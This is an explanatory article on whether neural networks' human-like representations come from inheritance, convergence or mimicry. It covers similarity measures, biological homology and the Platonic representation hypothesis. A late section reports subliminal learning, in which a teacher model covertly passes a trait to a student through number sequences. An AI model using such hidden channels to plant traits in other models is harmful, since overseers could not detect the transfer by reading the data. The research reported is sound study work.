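# Homology or convergence in the human-like representations of neural networks

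## How human and machine representations are compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Trained networks often organise what they process in ways that resemble human minds and brains. For example, people asked to judge similarity place "wolf" near "dog" and far from "truck". A language model's internal representations of these words typically have the same arrangement, although nobody programmed it and the model has never encountered a wolf or a truck. Researchers find comparable resemblances for photographs and whole sentences, and between network activity and brain activity.

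A network's representations could resemble human ones for several reasons. The network may have acquired a human trait from human-made data (inheritance), people and the network may have arrived separately at the same solution because they faced similar tasks and inputs (convergence), or the network may reproduce the outward signs of a human trait without the mechanism behind it (mimicry). Deciding between these explanations requires a measure of how similar two representations are, but a high score on the usual measures establishes less than it seems to.

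### What is inside a trained network

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, the network processes an example, and a program compares the output with the desired one (such as the next word of a text or the label of a photograph) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This happens millions of times or more. The error is measured only at the output, so the procedure doesn't directly specify what the middle layers should contain.

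A *representation*, in a brain or a neural network, is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about an input and that later processing can use. When a neural network processes the word "wolf", the activity levels of the units in a given layer form a list of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes this list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Two inputs have similar representations if their arrows point in similar directions. In neuroscience, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes a stimulus in the same way, by the pattern of activity it evokes across the neurons of a brain region or the voxels (small volume elements) of a brain scan.

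A *feature* is a property that a network represents, often as a direction in its activity. For example, movement along one direction might correspond to an animal being wilder or tamer. A *circuit* is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. For instance, features for fur, muzzle and ears can feed into a feature for "dog".

Researchers look for features in several ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's recorded activity to detect a chosen property, such as whether a word names an animal. If the probe also works on new words, the activity contains that information, though the network may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them inactive for any one input. This method does not require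 researchers to choose a property in advance. They name each direction afterward by inspecting the inputs that activate it most, and this interpretation can be wrong. In *steering*, researchers add a direction to the activity while the network runs and observe the output. If adding the supposed "wild animal" direction turns a story about a farm into a story about wolves, the direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish.

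### The measures

The most obvious way to compare two networks is to pair their units one by one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried this on four image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Some units had near-perfect counterparts in another network, with correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched units had correlations of only about 0.3. Groups of units often represented the same patterns but divided them up differently, so that one network might spread a set of face-like patterns over six units and another over five. Pairing units is even harder between a network and a brain. Most measures therefore compare whole populations of units.

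*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) avoids the pairing altogether. A researcher presents the same items to both systems, computes within each system how far apart every two items are, and then correlates the two sets of distances. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the idea to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, points out the practical gain: nobody has to work out which voxel corresponds to which unit. In the version that Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, use, the distance between two items is one minus the correlation of their activity patterns, and the score is

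$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho\left(D^{\text{human}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{model}}_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

The human distances can come from brain recordings or from behaviour. The largest behavioural source is the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, described in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025). Participants saw three photographs at a time, drawn from 1,854 objects, and picked the one that did not belong, which marked the other two as the most similar pair. The 4.7 million choices produce a map of perceived similarity, but it is noisy because two people who judge the same three pictures agree only about two-thirds of the time.

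A small case with invented numbers shows how RSA works and where it is weak. Four items give six pairs.

| Pair | Human distance | Model distance | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf–dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| dog–cat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| wolf–cat | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–truck | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 2, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 8, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - (6 \times 8)/(6 \times 35) = 0.77$. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the raw distances gives 0.90. Both correlations are high even though the model ranks the three animal pairs in the reverse of the human order. People place the wolf closest to the dog, while the model places it closest to the cat, and the correlation over those three pairs is −1. The high scores come entirely from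 the truck. Any system that separates animals from vehicles would do well here, even if it sorted the animals poorly.

Wu and Khosla found that 16 language models agreed on the broad similarities among sentences but differed on much of the fine detail. They compared the models with one another, not with people, using a version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) reweighted to focus on close neighbours. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when only the nearest 0.5% of sentences counted as neighbours.

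*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity, but it uses their sizes and not just their order. Let $M$ be a table of model activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and $N$ the matching table for a brain or a second network, each column shifted to have a mean of zero. For the common linear version, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give

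$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert M^{T}N\rVert^2}{\lVert M^{T}M\rVert\,\lVert N^{T}N\rVert},$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity tables, running from 0 to 1. The score stays the same if someone rotates either representation, shuffles its units or multiplies all its activity by one constant. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. A distinction that matters to behaviour but takes up little of the total variation, as the one between a wolf and a dog might, hardly registers.

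The *encoding score* takes another route and asks how well a model's activity predicts a brain's. A researcher fits a table of weights $B$ that turns model activity into predicted brain activity, then computes the share of the brain's variation that the prediction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert N - MB\rVert^2}{\lVert N\rVert^2}.$$

Some laboratories report the correlation between predicted and recorded activity instead. A model with as many independent units as there are stimuli can fit the data perfectly regardless of what it represents, so careful studies fit $B$ on one set of stimuli and score it on another. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) tracks this score through the training of DINOv3, a vision model, and adds two more. The spatial score measures whether deeper layers match regions farther from the primary visual cortex,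 and the temporal score measures whether they match later moments of the brain's response. The encoding score alone does not measure this ordering. It is also unaffected by anything in the model that the fit discards, because $B$ can amplify a minor feature and set a major one to zero.

Avitan and Golan tested how much this freedom interferes with identifying the right model, using simulations in which they knew the answer. They fitted 20 vision networks to the odd-one-out data, used each in turn to generate artificial "human" choices with a realistic amount of noise, and then fitted all 20 afresh to those choices. The network that had generated the choices ranked first in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of choices to learn from. This was partly because fitting changes each network's similarities, which reduces the differences between candidates. Avitan and Golan conclude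 that there is a trade-off between predictive accuracy and the ability to identify the right model.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that predicting well need not conflict with telling models apart. They propose allowing only the transformations needed to map one animal's brain onto another's, and running the mapping in both directions. In their test on networks that differed only in random seed and training order, plain linear regression predicted the middle layers only moderately well, because each layer's non-linear function had disturbed a nearly linear relation. A mapping that accounted for this function predicted better and also distinguished the layers better. This is compatible with Avitan and Golan's result, since freely chosen weights can make candidate models harder to tell apart even if a well-motivated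 restriction makes it easier again. But most published encoding scores come from ordinary regression, the kind of fit Avitan and Golan warn about.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* drops the distant pairs. For each item $i$, let $S_k(i)$ be the set of its $k$ closest items. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert S_k^{\text{human}}(i)\cap S_k^{\text{model}}(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

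Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) adopted this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after CKA showed only a very weak trend in their data. They reasoned that exact agreement on how far an orange is from Bill Gates may not matter much. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours within each set, which can greatly affect the score, as the four-item example shows. With $k=1$, people and model agree only on the truck's nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0.25. With $k=2$, every animal has the other two as neighbours in both systems, and the overlap is 1.

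One hypothetical model scores 0.25, 0.77, 0.90 or 1 on the same distances, depending on the measure used. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that the measures are not interchangeable and often conflict. The choice of test items matters just as much. Wu and Khosla gave one language model many sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" and another model the same sentences with the roles swapped, and agreement between the models barely dropped. Agreement was still 0.31 for lists of non-words. Much of a high score on ordinary sentences may therefore have little to do with their meaning.

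### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

Two systems behave alike if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have similar representations if their internal patterns of activity correspond, and they share a mechanism if corresponding parts carry out the same computation. Systems that behave alike can have different representations, and systems with similar representations can still use different mechanisms.

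Simple algebra shows that a network's behaviour does not determine its internal representation. A linear network with two layers of weights turns an input $x$ into the internal representation $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation to $QW_1x$ but leaves the output unchanged, since $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1 = W_2W_1$. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the solutions of such networks and were able to arrange the internal representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without any loss of performance. They also arranged the representations of a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits in the shape of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training images.

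Similar representations do not guarantee similar behavior either. Two networks can share $W_1$, and therefore both the representation and the computation that produces it, but behave differently because $W_2$ differs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function on every task derived from the input, but under a far stricter notion of similarity, in which the input itself must be recoverable from the representation. An RSA or CKA score on a few hundred stimuli does not come near that standard. The proof also concerns what could be read out of a representation, so it does not contradict Braun and colleagues' point, which is about what a particular network does read out.

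Braun and colleagues tested several pressures that might explain why separately trained systems so often have similar internal representations. Tolerance of noise in the weights forces a network into a representation that mirrors the task, because it favours solutions with small weights and economical internal activity. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs has this effect. Brains may face a similar pressure because their synapses fluctuate. If so, robustness would produce some representational similarity beyond what the shared task produces. The proof covers linear networks, and the experiments on non-linear ones were small. Architecture also affects representations. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same three tasks still clustered by architecture under CKA.

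In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found that networks with similar representations can work by different mechanisms. They trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 more with an added penalty that pushed internal units to specialise in single digits. Both groups were right about 98.5% of the time. The specialised networks scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA when compared with the ordinary ones, which scored 0.958 and 0.976 when compared with one another. No test could separate the groups on these scores. Yet the specialised networks sent each digit through more separate pathways, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28%, against 32% for the ordinary networks. The gap is modest and the networks are tiny, but a difference in mechanism that RSA and CKA both missed showed up in their accuracy on unfamiliar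 inputs. Circuit tracing, which identifies the units and pathways that produce a given behaviour, is meant to find such differences.

### Why a score cannot reveal an origin

Every formula above computes a number from two tables of activity or distances, without using the network's history. Suppose that one network learned from captions that people wrote, another learned from unattended wildlife and traffic cameras, and both ended up with the model distances in the table. Both would score 0.77 against the human column, even though the likeness might be inherited in the first network and convergent in the second. No refinement of the score, including a correction for chance agreement, would distinguish the two cases.

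If a fitted similarity score is sometimes highest for the wrong network even when the right one is among the candidates, it is even weaker evidence of how a network came to be the way it is. Evidence about origin has to come from comparisons in which the possible cause varies, such as between the same design trained with and without human data, or from human-like errors that the task itself does not reward. A similarity score can measure the outcome of such an experiment, provided that it captures the part of the resemblance in dispute.

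## What inheritance, convergence and mimicry mean for a trained network

The terms "homology" and "convergence" come from biologists' efforts to explain similarities between separate systems. Biologists also learned to distinguish a similarity from its explanation. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* treats similarity between proteins as an observation and homology as a hypothesis that would explain it.

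### Homology and convergence in biology

The anatomist Richard Owen introduced the idea of a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", a definition that *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* quotes. Owen identified homologues by structure and position and did not mention ancestry. In 1859, Charles Darwin argued that a human hand, a bat's wing, a porpoise's fin and a horse's leg have the same framework of bones because all of them are gradual modifications of an early ancestor's limb.

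The modern definition of homology follows Darwin. *Homology* (Fitch, 2000) defines two characters as homologous if they descend from a common ancestral character, usually diverging along the way. A character can be a gene, a body part or a behaviour. Two characters are analogous if they became alike by convergence from unrelated ancestral characters.

Fitch argues that homology does not come in degrees. Two proteins that are identical at 80% of their positions are not 80% homologous. By the same reasoning, a score of 0.8 on representational similarity analysis cannot mean that a network inherited 80% of its representation. Fitch allows one exception, for proteins whose parts have different histories. Enterokinase, for example, has several domains, each with relatives in a different group of proteins. A network's representation of animals could also have parts with different histories, with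 some distinctions taken from human captions and others from how the animals look.

Even in biology, whether two features arose independently depends on which feature one means and how far back one looks. Hall points out in *Descent with modification* (2003) that there is only one tree of life, so all features of all organisms are related to some degree.

### Bird wings, bat wings and the level of description

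Birds and bats both fly with forelimbs they inherited from a reptile that could not fly. Fitch concludes that the limbs are homologous and that flight is analogous. Ereshefsky (2012), in *Homology thinking*, notes that wings evolved three times among vertebrates, each time from different parts of the same limb. A bird's wing develops along the whole limb. In pterosaurs, the extinct flying reptiles, a membrane stretched from one very long finger, while a bat's membrane spans several fingers and reaches the hind leg. Whether a bat's wing is homologous to a bird's therefore depends on whether they are compared as forelimbs or as wings.

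Organs can also evolve separately out of inherited parts. Closely related genes regulate the development of the mouse's single-lens eye and the fly's many-faceted compound eye. *Primer and interviews* reports that when researchers switched on the mouse gene, *Pax6*, in fly tissue that would normally form other organs, the tissue grew extra eye facets of the fly type. Biologists call this pattern *deep homology*. According to the usual explanation, given in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, a common ancestor already had simpler precursors, such as a cell type or a group of interacting genes, and each lineage later evolved its own organ from them.

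The reverse also occurs. In most four-limbed animals, the fingers separate because the cells between them die, but in newts and salamanders they separate by growing faster than the tissue between them. Ereshefsky reports that biologists still treat the fingers as homologous, because fingers persisted through the lineage while the process that forms them changed.

A network's representations can also be convergent at one level and inherited at another. Suppose a network trained on captioned photographs separates red from green and draws the line between green and blue where English speakers do. It may separate red from green because the light differs, which is also why people do, but learn the exact position of the blue–green line from the captions. The red–green separation would then be convergent and the position of the blue–green line inherited. Deep homology also has a counterpart in networks.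 A language model rewarded for correct answers may independently develop a human-like habit of checking its arithmetic, but build it from concepts learned from human text during pretraining.

### Mimicry

Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting. According to *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, experiments published in 1935 showed that the stripes protect the flies. Inexperienced, laboratory-reared birds first attacked wasps, bees and their mimics alike, then learned to reject them. After meeting a wasp, the birds also avoided fairly crude imitations. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* explains that biologists count a likeness as mimicry when the animals that receive the signal have selected for it, and that the likeness need only be good enough to fool them.

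In a language model, the measure of error used in training plays the role of the bird. It favours outputs that match human text, whatever process produces them, and the argument that language models are mimics starts from this fact. A mimic still depends on what it copies. Without wasps, birds would have no reason to avoid striped flies, and the stripes would not protect the flies. Mimicry and inheritance therefore have the same kind of cause, the human trait, but differ in the process behind the outward signs.

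### A counterfactual test

This difference in causes suggests testing whether the network would still have its version of a human trait if the trait were different in humans but the world and the task were the same. If it would, the resemblance is convergent. Otherwise, it is due to inheritance or mimicry, and researchers have to examine the mechanism to tell which.

For example, Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, where English has one. A network trained on images with English captions might represent the two shades as close together. If it would have represented them as further apart had Russian speakers captioned the same images, the grouping depended on who wrote the captions; otherwise, it did not.

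"Task" here should mean the problem that the trait helps to solve, such as telling colours apart. If it meant a language model's training task, which is to predict human text, any change in people would change the task too, and the test could never find convergence. Text also reflects facts about the world as well as the traits of its writers. If people had never thought of wolves as dog-like but had still reported that wolves howl, hunt in packs and interbreed with dogs, a language model might have placed the two close together anyway. That grouping would count as convergent, because people would only have passed on facts about wolves.

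The test can also be misleading about a trait's history. A network may learn a trait from human text that it would otherwise have developed on its own, only more slowly. The test classifies this trait as convergent because the human version was not necessary, even though the network learned it from people's writing. To trace the trait's actual origin, researchers would need to find out when in training it appeared and which data produced it.

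We can't rerun human history with one trait changed, but we can use natural variation in that trait instead. *Who Resembles Whom?* lists criteria for separating true mimics among reef fishes from coincidental look-alikes. In true mimicry, the mimic's appearance varies from region to region along with that of the species it mimics. If the two vary independently, the likeness is a coincidence. A similar test for networks would train the same design on data from several human populations that differ in a trait, while keeping the subject matter the same. If the trait in the networks varies with the trait in the populations, it depends on people.

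### Why strict homology fits badly

Strict homology requires a lineage. Ereshefsky quotes the biologist Günter Wagner, who holds that the concept applies to "anything that forms a lineage", a line of descent in which inheritance continues through modification. Animals pass on genes that rebuild the machinery for making a limb or an eye. Text contains the outputs of minds but not the machinery that produced them. A network trained on it starts with random weights, so it has to build its own machinery to produce similar outputs.

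This difficulty remains even though the developmental process behind salamander fingers also changed, because that process changed within a line of animals that had fingers throughout. No such chain of intermediate forms connects a brain to a network. A closer biological parallel is *xenology*, Fitch's term for homology whose history includes the transfer of genetic material from one species to another. Plants, for example, have chloroplast genes that came from bacteria. But the plant's ancestor received working genes along with the bacterial machinery, whereas a network receives only a record of behaviour. "Inheritance" in networks is therefore a looser relation than homology in biology. It means that the human trait was a cause of the network's trait and that the network also acquired some of the underlying organisation.

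Human traits can reach a network by several routes, which differ in what they can transmit:

- Text records what people say, including their categories, opinions, reasoning and mistakes. It contains much less about skills that people rarely put into words, such as keeping one's balance on a bicycle.
- Labels impose human categories on images or sounds. If every training photograph has the label "wolf" or "dog", the network has to find a boundary between them, even where the animals themselves differ only gradually.
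- Ratings enter in post-training, when people compare a model's answers and a program adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This transmits the raters' tastes, including any taste for flattery.
- People photograph what interests them, so the choice of images passes on human attention even without captions. A collection full of faces gives a network much more practice with faces than a random sample of the visible world would.
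- Architecture is the one route that can carry something like machinery, because designers have borrowed ideas from brains, such as giving each visual unit a small patch of the image to process.

The choice of images is a borderline case. If people lost interest in faces, fewer faces would appear in the data and the network would represent them less well, so by the counterfactual test the representation depends on people. But people's interest in faces gave the network a different trait, the ability to tell faces apart, so the case is closer to a shared upbringing than to inheritance.

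### How strongly a shared trait supports a common origin

In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (2015), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel work out how much a shared trait supports common ancestry. They use the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses measures how strongly.

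Let $p$ be the base rate of a trait, meaning the probability that any one system has it. If two systems acquired their traits separately and independently, the probability that both have this one is $p \times p = p^2$. If both received it from one source with perfect transmission, either both have it or neither does, and the probability that both do is $p$. The ratio in favour of a common origin is

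$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

A trait with a base rate of 0.9 gives a ratio of 1.1, which is hardly any evidence, while a base rate of 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (National Humanities Center, 2010) draws a similar contrast. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which are useless to humans, so the likeness is good evidence of common ancestry. Sharks and dolphins are both shaped like torpedoes, but natural selection would probably give any large ocean predator that shape, related or not. Darwin called such adaptive likenesses "almost valueless" for tracing descent.

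Transmission is rarely perfect. For two lineages that split $t$ units of time ago and change at a rate $r$, Sober and Steel derive

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}.$$

At $t=0$ this equals $1/p$, and it sinks towards 1 as the lineages have more time to change. A network would receive a trait from people directly, so the formula needs a small adaptation, which is not in Sober and Steel. Let $f$ be the probability that training copies the human state, whatever it is. Otherwise the network arrives at its own state, which is the trait in question with probability $p$. The probability that both have the trait is then $p[f + (1-f)p]$, and dividing by $p^2$ gives

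$$1 + f\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A rare trait remains good evidence even when copying often fails. For a trait with $p = 0.01$, the ratio is 100 if copying always succeeds, 50.5 if it succeeds half the time, and 10.9 if it succeeds one time in ten. For a trait with $p = 0.9$, the ratio is at most about 1.1.

A shared environment can reduce the ratio even more, because the two systems are then not independent even if their origins are separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one environment in fifty favours a trait, that half of the systems there develop it, and that no system elsewhere does. The overall base rate is 0.01, which suggests a ratio of 100. But if we know that both systems face the same environment, separate origins would produce the trait in both with probability $\tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.005$, and a common origin would do so with probability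 0.01, so the ratio is only 2. The right value of $p$ is therefore the rate among systems that face the same world and task, which is one half in this example. For a network, researchers could estimate $p$ by training similar networks on the same world without human data.

Usefulness does not always weaken the evidence. In Sober and Steel's model, selection towards a trait lowers the ratio, but selection against the trait raises it, as does *stabilising selection*, which keeps lineages in whatever state they already have. If there are $k$ equally probable states and selection halves the rate of change, the ratio can grow by a factor of up to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{k}+1)$, or about 16 when there are 1,000 possible states. Sober and Steel suggest that this is why the genetic code is such strong evidence of common ancestry. Every organism needs a code, but many different codes might have worked,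 and changing an established one is harmful. Base-ten numerals in a language model's output are similar. They are useful, but any other base would be too, so the match with human practice suggests that the model learned them from human data.

The argument assumes that a trait is more probable in both descendants if the source had it. Sober and Steel construct an example with three possible states in which selection works in opposite ways in two lineages, making a shared trait about 13 times as probable under separate ancestry as under common ancestry. Post-training that penalises a human habit could break the same assumption. Helgeson, in *Modus Darwin reconsidered* (2018), objects more broadly that an inference from similarity to common ancestry is too limited to support Darwin's conclusions and that Darwin did not reason that way. A more important limit for networks is that a mimicked trait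 depends on the human trait just as an inherited one does, so a ratio of 100 in favour of a human source does not help to choose between inheritance and mimicry.

### What each origin predicts

The origin of a likeness affects what else we can infer from it. Ereshefsky, developing an earlier point by the philosopher Paul Griffiths, argues that detailed inferences are safer between homologues than between analogues. Someone who knows that one bird has hollow wing bones can expect them in another bird but not in a mosquito. The category "wing" includes the wings of birds, bats and insects, so it must contain more variation than bird wings alone. Griffiths made the same comparison between insect eyes and eyes in general.

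Convergence still supports inferences about whatever a function requires. Any wing, for example, has to be fairly rigid to provide lift. But function leaves many details open. Mosquitoes keep their balance with a pair of small clubs that flap because they evolved from hind wings, not because balance requires flapping.

The table applies this reasoning to networks. Entries with a dagger (†) are extrapolations that go beyond the biological literature.

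| | Inheritance | Convergence | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Similar even in details that the task does not require. Where text is the only carrier, similar only as far as human outputs constrain it† | Similar in what the task requires and free to differ elsewhere | Different behind the outward signs |
| Errors | Useless human quirks appear, as tailbones do in humans | Shared errors only where the same task, inputs or limits produce them† | Errors that people display in the data appear, and errors that leave no trace there do not† |
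| Unfamiliar inputs | Human-like responses continue as long as the inherited organisation still applies† | Human-like responses continue where the new input poses the same problem† | Human-like responses fail where training did not check the outward signs† |
| Values | Particular human motives, good and bad, can come across and guide action† | Only motives that help with the shared task appear, such as keeping options open† | The network produces the language of values, but different processes may guide its actions† |

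The inferences in the inheritance column are less secure for a trained network than for related organisms, because homology supports them best when the machinery itself has been copied. If a language model has a human bias in judging risk, the bias may well include the odd details that people put into writing, such as a greater dread of plane crashes than of car crashes. It is riskier to infer that the model also has the emotion that accompanies the bias in people. The shared errors row is the most useful for testing, because errors that the task does not reward are rare among separately trained systems.

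### A hard case: subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers without giving it the instruction, and it developed a preference for owls.

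The counterfactual test rules out convergence here, because changing the teacher's preference changes the student's even though the world and the number task stay the same. Blank and colleagues' work on the mechanism also counts against mimicry. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one main direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they reset the trained student's activity along its own new direction, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. The student has the teacher's internal organisation as well as its outward preference, so this is inheritance, even though a reader would find no reference to owls in the data.

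Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between models with the same starting weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training a student with those weights on the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia, a family of small open language models. It counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much that preference had increased among them.

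| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but transfer through numbers is far weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general command of language. A shared start gave no advantage in another procedure, where the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Those probabilities hold much more information than a list of numbers. Some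 of that information was fairly direct, since transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students to prefer wolves using a standard opening instruction. In the best setting, the students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, because the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, so the effect does not always depend on LoRA.

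In subliminal learning, a student model can come to resemble its teacher through two kinds of inheritance. When the two are copies of one model, the machinery that turns a shift in activity into talk of owls is homologous in the strict sense, since both received it from the same ancestor. The preference for owls, however, passed from teacher to student through training data. The mouse gene in the fly is a fair parallel, because a signal from outside triggered a structure that the fly built from its own parts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers some support for this reading. Students also acquired preferences for traits related to the teacher's, and often gained more on a related trait than on the one the teacher had. The student's own arrangement of concepts may therefore influence which traits the signal produces.

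People and networks share no starting weights, and human writing does not come with a probability for every possible next word. Both facts suggest that a person's traits would pass only weakly to a network through text with as little meaning as a list of numbers. Ordinary prose can convey more. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through natural-language text, even after filtering. A human trait could in principle reach a network the same way, through text that never mentions it, so searching the training data for explicit statements of the trait cannot rule out inheritance.

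## The view that networks converge on the structure of the world

People and networks learn about the same world, so their representations could be alike because both have captured how that world is organised. A network may therefore not need human data to develop human-like representations. The strongest version of this view is *universality*, the claim that all sufficiently capable systems come to share the same representations.

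### From convergent learning to the "Anna Karenina" scenario

Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether separately trained networks undergo "convergent learning". The units of their four image classifiers matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Since the networks differed only in their random starting weights, the experiment did not show what would happen with different designs, tasks or data.

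*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network works in its own way, and its parts are useless to any other. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, successful networks have roughly the same internal representations. If the second scenario is right, parts of one good network should work inside another, and parts of a better network should improve a weaker one.

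Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions by *model stitching*. They took the first layers of one network and the last layers of another, and trained only a simple connecting layer between them. The *stitching penalty* is the rise in error compared with the intact network. Stitching two networks with different random starts gave a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Stitching the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them gave a penalty of up to about 5 points. Stitching in an untrained network raised the error sharply, so the connecting layer alone could not explain the low penalties.

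The second prediction also held. Layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network that had learned from only 10,000. In another test, the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and the first half of the network's layers still worked as well as layers trained with the correct labels. So the images themselves must determine much of what early layers represent. But all of these networks processed images, and most comparisons were between networks of the same design.

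### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which combines the Anna Karenina scenario with the claim that successful networks converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Under this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that models them well enough recovers the structure of the world that produced them.

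Quanta Magazine explains why the hypothesis depends so much on comparisons between vision and language. Two networks trained on the same data may agree because both have learned its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different data is better evidence that they reflect the same world, and agreement between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text is better still.

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence.

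The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell wolves from trucks can rely on fur, wheels or the background. Most of those shortcuts fail if it must also tell wolves from dogs, estimate an animal's age and predict where it will run. Next-word prediction is a strong constraint because continuing a text can require arithmetic, geography or a guess about what somebody wants.

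**Larger models find good solutions more easily.** If one representation is best for a given kind of training, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while larger networks of various designs can all learn it.

**Training favours simple solutions.** Huh and colleagues argue that training steers networks towards simple fits, and does so more strongly in larger networks. Without this preference, larger networks might be more diverse, because they can fit the same data in many complicated ways. Some training procedures encourage simplicity by penalising large weights, but the preference appears even without a penalty.

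The first pressure cannot produce convergence alone, because linear networks can perform identically with very different internal representations, as the networks with elephant-shaped representations showed. The argument therefore relies on simplicity to narrow down the solutions that work. Whether this leads to convergence depends largely on whether the same solutions are simple for different systems. A representation that is simple for one network design could be complex for another, or for a brain.

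### Why two kinds of data can give the same representation

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised case where the world is a sequence of separate events, and each event produces an observation, such as an image or a word. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time, and $P(a)$ the probability of $a$ alone.

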